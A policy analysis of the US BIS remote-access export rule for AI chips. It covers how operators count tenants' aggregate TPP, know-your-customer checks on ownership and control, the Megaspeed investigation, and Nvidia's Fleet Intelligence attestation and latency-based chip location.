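Suppose an operator has linked data centers in Osaka and Tokyo. One restricted company has 500 H100s in Osaka, about 7.9 million TPP. An unrelated restricted company has 400 in Tokyo, about 6.3 million TPP. Neither company exceeds the threshold alone, but together they have about 14.2 million TPP.

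Because the sites are linked, the rule treats them as one pool. The result depends on whether the operator has to add the two tenants' compute together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule does not clearly resolve this, and AnJie Broad also treats the question as open. BIS's own preamble is inconsistent, referring to supplying computing power to "an entity" in one passage and to "companies" in others. Morrison Foerster lists how to calculate the total among the main issues for industry to raise in comments on the rule.

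The word "companies" suggests a combined total, which also fits BIS's concern with data centers that supply large volumes of computing power to restricted companies as a group. But the plural is weak evidence, and a count per company would fit equally well with BIS's concern about any one of them training an advanced model. An operator that records both a subtotal for each restricted company and the combined total will have the figure it needs under either reading.

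Even if BIS counted each company separately, it might well treat two subsidiaries of the same Beijing parent as one company. It has grouped companies before. When the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule limited where approved operators could put their chips, it counted chips owned by an operator together with those of "all its subsidiary and parent entities", according to the regulations as reproduced at CustomsMobile. That provision applied to chip owners, so it doesn't settle how to group the companies that rent chips. If BIS wants a similar rule for tenants, it will probably have to say so.

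The link between the sites also needs evidence. Whether two data centers are linked depends on how the network connects them and whether the operator can actually schedule work across both. AnJie Broad says that common ownership or a business partnership is not enough. Two sites that share a login page and a billing department are probably separate. The case for treating them as linked is strong if the scheduler can move a job from Osaka to Tokyo when Osaka is full and the sites copy data between them. An engineer can create such a link by changing a few settings, so the operator needs to know whether the sites were linked at each count.

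The descriptions of the rule do not make clear whether chips in the United States count toward the total at a linked site abroad. National Law Review points out that chips installed in an American data center have not been exported, so the rule does not cover computing power rented only from that site. But if a restricted company rents 500 H100s in Virginia and 400 at a linked site in Dublin, the Dublin chips are below the threshold while the combined pool is above it.

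### Peak capacity or average use

In the second example, one restricted company uses 2,000 H100s for a quarter of the month and none for the rest. Its compute peaks at about 31.7 million TPP but averages 7.9 million over the month.

The threshold very probably applies to peak TPP rather than an average over time. National Law Review quotes the rule as covering a data center that provides "access to" more than 12 million aggregate TPP, and Jones Day describes the trigger as "accessible computing power". An average would require a set period, and none of the law firms' summaries mentions one. A monthly average would also be easy to exploit. A company could use 7,500 H100s for three days in every 30, a peak of nearly 119 million TPP, and still average just under 12 million.

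The summaries do not mention a minimum duration either. On a literal reading, ten minutes with 800 H100s would be enough. BIS might not pursue such a case, but operators have no published guidance that says it wouldn't.

An operator that has ruled out averaging can still define the chips a tenant "can use" in several ways. The table shows how the count could differ for one restricted tenant in the same month.

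| What the operator counts | H100s | Aggregate TPP | Over 12 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most its account settings would let it start | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes |
| Chips its contract reserves for it | 800 | 12.7 million | Yes |
| The most it had running at one time | 700 | 11.1 million | No |
| Its average number running over the month | 500 | 7.9 million | No |
| That average, adjusted for 40 percent utilization | 200 | 3.2 million | No |

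A reservation is access in any ordinary sense, because the tenant could start using all 800 chips at any time. Account limits are harder to interpret because cloud companies may set them higher than they could supply, so a limit of 1,000 does not prove that 1,000 chips were available. An operator can avoid this problem by setting the limit lower. If it has only one restricted tenant and only H100s, a hard limit of 757 across its linked sites would keep that tenant below the threshold without anyone checking a monthly report.

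A tenant's share of capacity can also differ from its share of use under the older control, where BIS looks at whether a restricted company is the "primary" remote user. BIS's explanation, as Holland & Knight quote it, refers to both "total compute" and "data center computing capacity". Suppose a restricted tenant has 400 of a site's 1,000 H100s and runs them constantly, while the other 600 are busy a third of the time. The tenant has 40 percent of the capacity but does 67 percent of the computing. The reference to capacity favors the 40 percent figure, but an operator whose usage records show 67 percent would still want legal advice.

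### What 12 million TPP can train

Researchers usually measure the training of an AI model by the total number of arithmetic operations it took. To get from aggregate TPP to that total, divide by the bit length to get operations per second, and then allow for time and efficiency:

operations = (aggregate TPP ÷ bit length) × 10¹² × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a real job achieves. It is always below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Forty percent is a reasonable assumption for a well-run training job.

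At 16 bits, 758 H100s have a peak speed of about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At 40 percent utilization for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training at 8 bits with the same utilization would double that total without changing the TPP.

Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, puts GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus at around 10²⁵ operations. This figure is an order of magnitude, so the comparison is rough. In 90 days, 758 H100s would provide about a quarter of that amount, and they would need about 13 months to reach it. They would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which, according to Harithas, the Diffusion Rule defined the frontier.

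DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, provides a more exact comparison. DeepSeek reported that the model's final training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic but slower connections between chips. That training would take about five months on 758 chips. DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments, so a company starting from nothing would need more chip-hours.

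These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and training a leading model today probably takes far more computing power than 758 H100s could provide in a useful time. But the threshold is low enough to cover a lot of much less demanding work. BIS also wants to control the running of advanced models, which takes less computing power than training them, and a company can do plenty of useful experiments with a few hundred H100s.

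The license requirement in § 744.24 doesn't cap the total computing a restricted company can do, because it doesn't limit how long the company can use the chips. A tenant that ran 757 H100s for a year at 40 percent utilization would perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, close to Harithas's figure for GPT-4, and its operator wouldn't need a license. A tenant that rented 2,000 H100s for one week would perform about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, one-twentieth as many, but its operator would need one.

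Limiting capacity still has advantages. Developers want results while they are still useful, so slowing a training run makes it less valuable. An operator can also tell before accepting a customer whether the order exceeds a capacity limit. With a limit on total operations, it would have to keep a running count and cut the customer off at the limit. But a company can get around a capacity limit quite easily if it is willing to wait longer or can split its work among several operators.

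### Where the count breaks down

Suppose a restricted company rents 700 H100s from each of four unrelated operators. Each operator correctly records 11.1 million TPP and concludes that this total is below the threshold. Across the four operators, the company has 2,800 chips and 44.3 million TPP. At 40 percent utilization, those chips could perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days.

Those 2,800 chips would be less useful than a single cluster of the same size. Training one large model requires the chips to exchange huge amounts of data, and connections between distant sites are much slower than those inside a building. But many jobs divide up easily, including running finished models, generating training data and testing different designs. For these jobs, four separate clusters may be almost as good as one.

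None of the four operators can detect the arrangement from its own records. The restricted company knows the total, but it isn't the one that needs a license for the chips. BIS could add up the figures if it had them, but § 744.24 does not appear to require an operator below the threshold to report its tenants' capacity.

A reseller creates the opposite problem. An operator might rent 3,000 H100s, about 47.5 million TPP, to a Singapore reseller with 40 customers. If three of those customers are restricted companies, the operator needs to know how many chips they can use, but its records may show only one tenant with 3,000 chips. The reseller may also move customers between chips every few minutes, so only the reseller's scheduler records which customer used which chips. If the reseller refuses to share those records, the operator can either count all 3,000 chips as restricted, which will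 usually put the count over the threshold, or accept the reseller's word.

Resellers can also pool capacity from several operators. Suppose a reseller gives a restricted customer 300 H100s at each of four data centers. That is 4.7 million TPP per site and 19 million in total. If the reseller's software runs the four sites as a single pool and copies data between them, they may well count as "linked", even though only the reseller connects them. The rule's definition, as Legal 500 quotes it, includes "physical and virtual facilities". An operator could therefore be linked to other sites without knowing it. An operator that rents to resellers would have to ask what else those resellers connect to its chips.

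The compute a customer uses is even harder to count when AI services are sold by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. Many AI companies charge customers for the number of tokens a model reads and writes, and the customers never rent chips. The company running the model mixes requests from thousands of customers on the same hardware, so it can't base the count on a record of chips allocated to each customer.

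A model's provider could estimate how much compute a customer uses from the number of tokens it buys. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter (adjustable weight) for each token. If a restricted company buys a trillion tokens a month from a model with 70 billion parameters, that comes to about 1.4 × 10²³ operations. An H100 at 20 percent utilization performs about 5.1 × 10²⁰ operations in 30 days, so the customer is using the equivalent of 273 chips, or 4.3 million in total processing performance (TPP). If its busiest hour is three times the average, it would need about 820 chips during that hour, or 13 million TPP. All these assumptions are easy to dispute, and changing the utilization to 40 percent would halve the results.

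The estimate may not matter legally, because selling a model's answers may not count as providing the model. If it does count, somebody has to decide whether to include only the chips that answer the restricted company's requests or all the chips the tenant used to train the model. The first count could easily be a few dozen H100s and the second several thousand.

Tenants can also share a single chip. An operator can divide an H100 into as many as seven partitions and give each to a different customer, or let customers take turns on the whole chip. Suppose an operator splits each of 1,400 H100s evenly between a restricted company and a local bank. The restricted company's total is 11.1 million TPP if half of each chip is counted, or 22.2 million if every chip it can reach is counted in full.

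The instructions for calculating aggregate TPP refer to whole chips. The version of the EAR at CustomsMobile, which predates the remote access rule, told license applicants to add "the TPP for each integrated circuit" and encouraged them to send BIS the information behind their calculation. That made sense for shipments, which contain whole chips. For rentals, counting each tenant's share of a chip seems fairer when the partitions are fixed. When tenants take turns and one can sometimes use the whole chip, the chip's full rating better measures what that tenant can access. Commentators have said little about this, and an operator close to the threshold would be wise to count whole chips until BIS says otherwise.

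### Proposals for standard reports

The FinOps Foundation, an industry group, publishes a specification called FOCUS, a common format that cloud companies can use to present the account, service, region, period, quantity and cost of each charge. Its purpose is to help customers understand their bills, but a verifier could also use such records to compare several operators without learning a new layout for each. The verifier would still have to work out how many chips each charge covers and their TPP, and find the company behind each account.

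In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed a regulatory version in which cloud companies would act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, with record keeping as one of their roles. They argued that providers could work out how much computing a customer's job had used from information they mostly had already, without reading the customer's code or data. This would measure use, so it would complement a capacity threshold. For example, it would identify the tenant that kept 757 H100s busy all year. But a report of 100,000 chip-hours in a month would not show whether the customer had 139 chips throughout or 2,000 for about two days.

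The US government was then developing reporting requirements based on both measures. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set initial reporting thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for most training runs and a capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second for computing clusters. In September 2024, BIS proposed quarterly reports from companies above similar thresholds, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS issued a final rule. The cluster threshold equaled roughly 100,000 H100s, more than 130 times the capacity in the remote access rule, so the reports would have missed almost all the rentals that now matter.

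The closest thing to a compute report in the current rule is the filing for commercial recommender systems. AnJie Broad says it must contain the name of each restricted company, the total TPP of the chips provided to or for it, and due diligence material showing that it uses them only for recommendations. On its web page *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, BIS links to reporting instructions for the rule's exclusions and warns that they may change. BIS therefore expects somebody to be able to produce a TPP figure for an individual company. But the filing applies only to companies that want to use the exclusion, and AnJie Broad does not say whether the figure should be a peak, a reservation or something else.

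A more general report could start with the same three items and include a standard identifier for the ultimate parent, the number of chips of each model, the peak capacity, the chip-hours used and any linked sites. If each of the four operators with 700 H100s had to file one, BIS could match the identifiers and find the combined 44.3 million TPP, which none of the operators can see. To do this, BIS would have to collect reports from operators below 12 million TPP. A reporting threshold of 1 million TPP, for example, would cover any operator that rented 64 H100s to a restricted company.

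## Establishing who the customer is and whom it works for

Matching reports from several operators works only if each operator has traced its tenant to the right ultimate parent. Banks have long done this kind of work, verifying who a customer is, looking for the people behind a company, and monitoring the account after it opens. Cloud KYC borrows the procedure, but banks are mainly looking for criminals and sanctioned people, while an operator needs to know whether an otherwise lawful business has its headquarters, owner or client in a restricted country.

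BIS says that chip exporters and data centers must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, but it does not appear to have prescribed a procedure.

### Checking a new tenant

The operator should first take the tenant's registered name, number and directors from the official company register, rather than from the tenant, and confirm that whoever signs the contract has the authority to do so. Many companies also have a Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code used in finance. The entry for the code can name the company's direct and ultimate parents, which would help BIS match reports, but a company may leave a parent out if it gives a reason.

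A customer's headquarters may be in a different country from its registered office. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) describes Chinese companies that "Singapore-wash", or base themselves in Singapore to reduce the risks of US-China tension. An operator would be unwise to treat a company with a Singapore address as Singaporean if it holds its board meetings in Beijing and employs most of its managers there. Office leases, staff numbers by country and tax residence certificates are better evidence than the address on an invoice.

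To find the ultimate parent, the operator follows the shareholders upward until it reaches a company that no other company controls. Multiplying the ownership percentages along the way can give the wrong answer. If a Shenzhen company owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 60 percent of the tenant, the Shenzhen company's economic share of the tenant is only 36 percent, but it controls the tenant because it can outvote everyone else at both levels. Three unrelated Chinese funds that each own 20 percent of a tenant together own most of it, but none of them is its parent.

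The answers to the supplier's wider questions about ownership and control depend on where each owner lives. National Law Review quotes the rule as referring to persons "located or headquartered" in a restricted country. That wording seems to cover a Singapore citizen who lives in Shanghai but not a Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore, so the operator needs proof of address more than a passport. The quoted wording also sets no minimum stake, so taken literally it covers any publicly traded tenant with one small shareholder in Shanghai. Operators will have to choose a cut-off and be ready to defend it.

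Someone can also control a company without owning it, for example through a right to appoint directors or veto the budget. BIS addressed a similar problem in its 2025 rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, which it suspended that November. Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements For Transactions Involving Affiliates* (2025) reports that BIS called for extra checks where a company shared board members with a blacklisted company or showed "other indicia of control", even if the ownership share was below 50 percent. An operator could look for the same ties between a tenant and a restricted company.

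The operator should then ask what the tenant will do with the chips. Katten recommends getting a written statement of use that covers model training. The statement does not prove how the tenant actually uses the chips, but the operator can compare it with the tenant's later behavior, and a tenant that lied has broken its contract.

Screening means comparing the names of the tenant and its owners and directors with government lists of restricted parties. The US government combines its main lists into a free Consolidated Screening List. Software has to allow for different spellings, since one Chinese name can be written several ways in the Latin alphabet. Finding no match is weak evidence that a tenant is not a restricted company, because that depends on its headquarters and parent, and no list includes every company based in China.

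After sign-up, the operator has to repeat some of these checks, because a tenant could pass them and be bought by a Beijing company two months later. The operator can rescreen names automatically and require tenants to report changes in ownership. It should also review a tenant again if the tenant requests many more chips or an unfamiliar company pays its bill.

### A Singapore tenant with a lender in Shenzhen

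Suppose a young Singapore company wants to rent 900 H100s, about 14.2 million TPP, from an operator in Malaysia. The company's director is a Singapore citizen, and its only shareholder is a Cayman Islands holding company. The founder, who lives in Singapore, owns 70 percent of the holding company, and a Hong Kong company with a parent in Shenzhen owns the other 30 percent. Morrison Foerster notes that US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China.

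The founder owns most of the holding company but can decide very little. The Shenzhen company has also lent the holding company $60 million, and the loan agreement lets the lender appoint three of the five directors and approve every large contract. If the holding company misses a payment, the lender can buy the founder's shares for one dollar. The first payment is due before the tenant expects any revenue.

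The table shows where an operator could find each link.

| Fact | Document | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| The Cayman company owns the tenant | Singapore company register extract | Anyone, for a small fee |
| The founder and the Hong Kong company own the Cayman company | Cayman company's register of members | The Cayman company, which can supply a certified copy |
| The Shenzhen company owns the Hong Kong company | Hong Kong company's annual return | Anyone, for a small fee |
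| The tenant owes its parent a large sum | Tenant's audited accounts | Often anyone, otherwise the tenant |
| The parent borrowed the money in Shenzhen | Cayman company's accounts or loan agreement | The Cayman company |
| The lender chooses the directors | Loan agreement, shareholders' agreement and articles of association | The parties |
| The lender pays the tenant's bills | Details of incoming payments | The operator or its bank |

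The public documents show that the tenant is a new company with a Cayman owner and a large debt to that owner. They do not show a link to Shenzhen, but they are enough to justify asking where the owner got the money. If the tenant has pledged its own assets as security for the loan, the lender's name may also appear in Singapore's public register of charges. Singapore also requires companies to report their controllers to the government, but outsiders cannot search the register of controllers, so the operator would have to ask for the tenant's copy.

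A tenant may refuse to share the loan agreement because it is confidential. The operator could instead accept a law firm's letter confirming that nobody in a restricted country can appoint directors or direct the business. The letter is weaker evidence because the firm may see only the papers its client chooses to show. If the founder has an unwritten understanding with the lender, it won't appear in any document, and the operator might have only the payments as evidence.

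Even with every document, the legal answer is not entirely clear. If "ultimate parent" includes a company that controls another by contract, as Holland & Knight think it may, the tenant is a restricted company and the operator needs a license. If the term covers only ownership, the tenant may not be restricted, although the supplier would still have to learn of the Chinese control. The doubt disappears if the loan agreement also requires the tenant to deliver its trained models to the lender, because the operator would then be providing the compute "for" a Shenzhen company, whoever owned the tenant.

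### The customer's customer

A rule that covered only the operator's direct customer would be very easy to avoid. A Beijing company that cannot rent enough chips itself could hire an independent contractor in Singapore, whose ownership raises no concerns, to rent them, train a model and send back the weights. BIS therefore also counts compute that a tenant uses to train or provide models for a restricted company. For the same reason, Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) tells operators to ask who ultimately benefits from the computing as well as who signed the contract.

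An operator can learn a fair amount about whom a tenant works for without seeing the tenant's work. Many companies name their clients on their websites or announce large deals, and a tenant's accounts may break down revenue by country. The operator can also check whether the order is plausible for a company of the tenant's size. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, 900 H100s cost about $15.8 million a year. If the tenant has 20 employees and $1 million in revenue, somebody else is probably paying, and the operator should find out who. An investor is an acceptable source of the money if it has no claim on the models.

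To learn more, the operator needs the tenant's cooperation. It can require the tenant to name every client for whom it trains models, and to pass the same requirement on to those clients. The operator can realistically expect honest answers about a few large clients, but a tenant is much less likely to know the ultimate parent of every small business that uses its model, or what a client does with a copy of the weights two years later.

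Some tenants publish their model weights for anyone to download, and companies in China will almost certainly download the weights of any good model. BIS does not appear to have said whether the tenant has then "provided" a model to a restricted company. An operator could easily identify such a tenant, because the weights are public, but would not know whether it needed a license.

The EAR's knowledge standard somewhat limits how much an operator must do to establish who its customers are and whom they work for. An operator has a good argument that it did not know of a hidden client if it asked sensible questions, recorded the answers and followed up on contradictions, but not if it avoided asking because it suspected the answer.

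### From stopping hackers to controlling compute

The US government first considered identity checks for cloud customers as a way to catch hackers, who often rent American servers under false names. An executive order of January 2021 directed the Commerce Department to propose rules for these checks. In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim applied the idea to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They proposed that the government set a compute threshold and adjust it over time. Providers would identify customers above the threshold, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government.

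Egan and Heim also thought controlling rentals could be more precise than controlling chip sales. A cloud company can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time, whereas a chip maker cannot take back a chip it has sold. That argument depends on the cloud company knowing who its customer is and wanting to enforce the rules. A small operator that relies on one large customer may not want to.

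In his executive order on AI that same month, President Biden directed Commerce to require reports when foreign customers trained large models. In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that combined this requirement with the older project. The rule would have required American providers of infrastructure as a service (rented servers on which customers run their own software) to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners. A beneficial owner was any individual who owned or controlled at least 25 percent of the customer, or who exercised substantial control over it even without owning any of it. The proposal also included requirements for foreign resellers and exemptions from the identification program.

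President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on AI training. He did not revoke the 2021 order, so Commerce could still have finalized the identity checks, but it does not appear to have done so. The 2024 proposal would have covered American cloud companies and their resellers, while the remote access rule covers chips in data centers abroad. Neither requires an operator in Virginia to check who owns a tenant that rents 2,000 H100s there, although sanctions and other export controls may still apply.

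In May 2025, BIS tried a lighter approach for data centers worldwide. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, a BIS policy statement made it a warning sign if chips or services were going to an infrastructure provider that would train models for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, because the models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained such models could be added to the Entity List, BIS's main trade blacklist. National Law Review reports that BIS issued separate guidance the same day telling exporters to look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts.

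Under the May 2025 policy, an operator training a model for a Hangzhou clothing retailer could have continued once it was satisfied that the model had no military use. Under the remote access rule, the same operator needs a license above 12 million TPP, even if the model only writes product descriptions. The operator now has to know who the client is instead of predicting what the model might eventually do.

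### What identity checks achieve in banking

Studies of shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide their owners, give some idea of how well KYC works. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries that form companies for clients. They randomly varied the wording, including how risky the customer seemed and whether the email mentioned the international rules.

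Those rules called for the firms to identify the real owner. In 48 percent of replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the rules did not make firms more likely to follow them, which is a discouraging sign for the notices that chip suppliers now have to send to data centers.

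The experiment measured whether firms asked for documents, not whether the documents would have exposed a skilled liar. Other evidence suggests that serious offenders hide behind companies. *The Puppet Masters* (2011), a World Bank and United Nations study by Emile van der Does de Willebois and colleagues, examined 213 large corruption cases. In 150 of them, someone used at least one company or similar arrangement to conceal ownership. Because the study covered only cases that came to light, it cannot show how often KYC checks deterred or stopped such schemes.

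An operator has some advantages over the firms in the email experiment. It may negotiate for weeks over a contract worth millions of dollars, and it deals with the customer every month afterward. It can justify the expense of reviewing a loan agreement, which a firm selling companies by email cannot. But it has far more to lose by turning the customer away. Without audits or test purchases like those in *Global Shell Games*, it would be optimistic to assume that operators will do better than banks.

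### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power. American investigators have been looking into it since 2024, but they have not publicly established who controlled it or where all its chips went.

According to Khaleej Times, Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Its filings list a sole owner, Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023. The two companies have the same two officers, both Singapore citizens. Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from zero to $294 million, but its cash flow statement shows only $844,555 spent on investing activities in 2024. Supplier credit, customer deposits or some other financing could explain the difference. A KYC analyst would want to know who provided the financing and on what terms.

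The main allegations come from the press. A *New York Times* investigation from October 2025, summarized in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, reported that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and allegedly made them available to Chinese companies or sent them on to China. The investigation also traced Megaspeed to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors. Two months later, Bloomberg reported that US officials were investigating Megaspeed's ownership and possible smuggling, according to ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026). When the news agency AFP called the number on Megaspeed's website, the person who answered said it was a residential line and did not know the company, according to IBTimes Australia's *Megaspeed International*.

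Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence of any violations concerning the illicit transfer of chips". In November 2026, it told the Associated Press that it had hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation (黃, 2026, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*). ABP Live reports that Nvidia's inquiry also found no evidence of diversion, but that inquiry was not independent because Nvidia had sold Megaspeed the chips.

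The Department of Justice (2026), in a joint statement with Commerce, confirmed that Commerce opened the Megaspeed investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents and Singapore police visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that the statement does not announce charges or say which rules or items are at issue.

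Malaysia and Singapore are investigating too. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rents data center space there. Malaysia's trade ministry says it never gave Speedmatrix a permit to re-export American AI chips, and it is working with customs to find out whether any left the country, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. None of these investigations has produced a public finding that Megaspeed broke the law.

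Public accounts conflict on who ran the company. Khaleej Times cites media reports that Huang Le (Alice Huang's Chinese name) stopped being managing director in late 2023. According to the American statement, she was chief executive in June 2025. Megaspeed says she left that August. An operator or supplier that relied on the list of officers would have missed her role.

Who controlled Megaspeed matters whether or not any chips were smuggled. If its ultimate parent was in China, then from November 2023 suppliers needed a license to send it covered chips, even chips that never left Malaysia. If it was independent, renting capacity to Chinese companies looked lawful under BIS's older advice, though BIS now disputes that for some large users. The remote access rule's questions about ownership and control are partly meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings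 or spinoffs", a phrase National Law Review quotes from the preamble.

A supplier that checked only the trade blacklist would have had no warning about Megaspeed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reports that the company was still not listed on 10 November 2026, about two years after the investigation began. Senator Maria Cantwell has criticized Commerce for the delay, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. There may still be good reasons not to list a company during a criminal investigation.

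### Cost, competition and access to contracts

Large cloud companies let customers open accounts in minutes, and tracing the owners of every account would be slow and expensive. To avoid this, Egan and Heim proposed checking only customers that use a great deal of compute. A customer renting 758 H100s at $2 per chip-hour would pay about $13.3 million a year, so even a $20,000 investigation would cost the operator about 0.15 percent of the first year's revenue from that customer.

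That answer works less well if BIS adds together the TPP of all restricted tenants. A hundred tenants with eight H100s each have a combined 12.7 million TPP, and nobody would spend $20,000 checking each one. A small operator could limit its lightly checked accounts to 700 H100s in total. Even if restricted companies held all of those accounts, the chips would total only 11.1 million TPP, leaving room for a few dozen more chips for known restricted tenants. A large cloud company could not run its business under such a cap, so it would need at least a basic automated check on every tenant.

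Operators may also worry that strict checks will send customers to less careful competitors. The rule applies to covered chips worldwide, so a competitor with H100s faces the same requirements, whether or not BIS checks compliance. A competitor could buy Huawei's Ascend chips instead, but according to Mondaq, BIS has warned that using those also "risks violating" the EAR.

Access to contracts is a harder problem. A tenant's agreements with its clients contain prices and technical plans, and often a confidentiality clause. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that operators may need to amend their contracts with tenants, and tenants may need to amend their contracts with customers. A tenant halfway through a three-year contract has little reason to agree to new terms.

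As a compromise, an independent auditor could read the agreements and tell the operator only whether any client has a parent in a restricted country and whether the tenant trains or provides models for that client. The auditor can still miss a contract that the tenant withholds, and privacy law may limit what the operator can tell its supplier. Katten recommends that new contracts ban resale and use by restricted companies, and give the operator the right to audit, suspend and terminate. Without a right to suspend service, an operator that discovers a hidden client in Beijing may have to choose between breaking its contract and violating the EAR.

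## Checking where chips are with vendor software

Company registers and contracts help establish who a tenant is, but they cannot show that the chips in an operator's inventory are still in its data center. Nvidia has software that collects reports from the servers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States.

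### What Fleet Intelligence does

The software, Fleet Intelligence, is mainly a tool for keeping large numbers of GPUs running well. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves. It is now generally available and free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of Nvidia's data center GPUs.

The customer installs a small program called the agent on each server. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, this involves downloading a package and running a few commands. If nobody enrolls a server, its GPUs don't appear in the system.

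The agent streams data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. According to Nvidia (2026), the data cover the power, temperature, clock speed, utilization, memory and error codes of each GPU, as well as the server's processor, disk and network use, its drivers and its containers (packages of software that run separately from each other). The customer sees the results on a web portal, either for its whole fleet or by "compute zone", a group of servers enrolled at the same location.

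Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning it cannot change a server's settings. The agent's source code is public, so an operator can check what data it collects, but the code does not show what Nvidia does with that data afterward.

The most useful part for export controls is the inventory. If an operator told BIS it has 2,000 GPUs in Osaka but only 1,600 are reporting, an auditor can ask about the other 400. But whoever controls a server also controls the ordinary software on it, and could make that software report GPUs that are not there.

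Attestation makes this kind of forgery much harder. Each GPU that supports it holds a secret key and a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. The agent requests measurements of the GPU's firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip) and configuration, and the GPU signs them with its key. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with reference values from when Nvidia built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence runs this check daily or on demand.

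Passing the check is good evidence that the answer came from a genuine Nvidia GPU with unaltered firmware, but it doesn't show where the GPU is, since one in Shenzhen could pass as easily as one in Osaka.

Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of chips: Hopper (including the H100 and H200), Blackwell (including the B200 and B300), and the newer Vera Rubin. It offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so an operator with H100s gets telemetry without signed proof. This seems to be a limit of the service rather than the H100, because *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports a working prototype on H100s of a location check that relies on attestation.

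AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in GPUs, publishes an open-source monitoring program, the ROCm Data Center Tool, which gives operators similar readings but does not verify where a chip is. Microsoft rents out H100s through its cloud in a "confidential computing" mode that lets tenants request attestation. This mode protects the tenant's data from the operator and was not designed to give a regulator information about either of them.

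### From optional to compulsory

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites in person after delivery.

Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to companies that refuse. Contract terms could make the telemetry compulsory. The requirement also does not seem to cover an American cloud company's site in Malaysia or a Malaysian bank that owns its servers.

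A hundred thousand GPUs is a modest number. Nvidia runs hundreds of thousands in its own cloud service, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Most customers covered so far also chose to install the software, which a company diverting chips is unlikely to do.

Nvidia's general-release announcement does not explain how Fleet Intelligence determines a chip's location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the software uses server telemetry and communication delays. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing a method based on communication delays between chips and Nvidia's own servers, reportedly starting with Blackwell. An auditor should ask which method produced each location, because a compute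 zone may only be the location the customer gave when enrolling the server.

### Locating a chip by response time

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km per millisecond. If a server at a known location sends a message and gets a reply after 1 millisecond, the signal has traveled at most 200 km in total. The chip that replied is therefore no more than 100 km away:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

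The real distance is almost always shorter, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays.

To make sure the right chip is replying, the server sends a random number for it to sign with its secret key. Because the number is random, the chip cannot prepare the answer in advance. The server also counts signing time as travel time, so 2 milliseconds of computation adds 200 km to the possible range.

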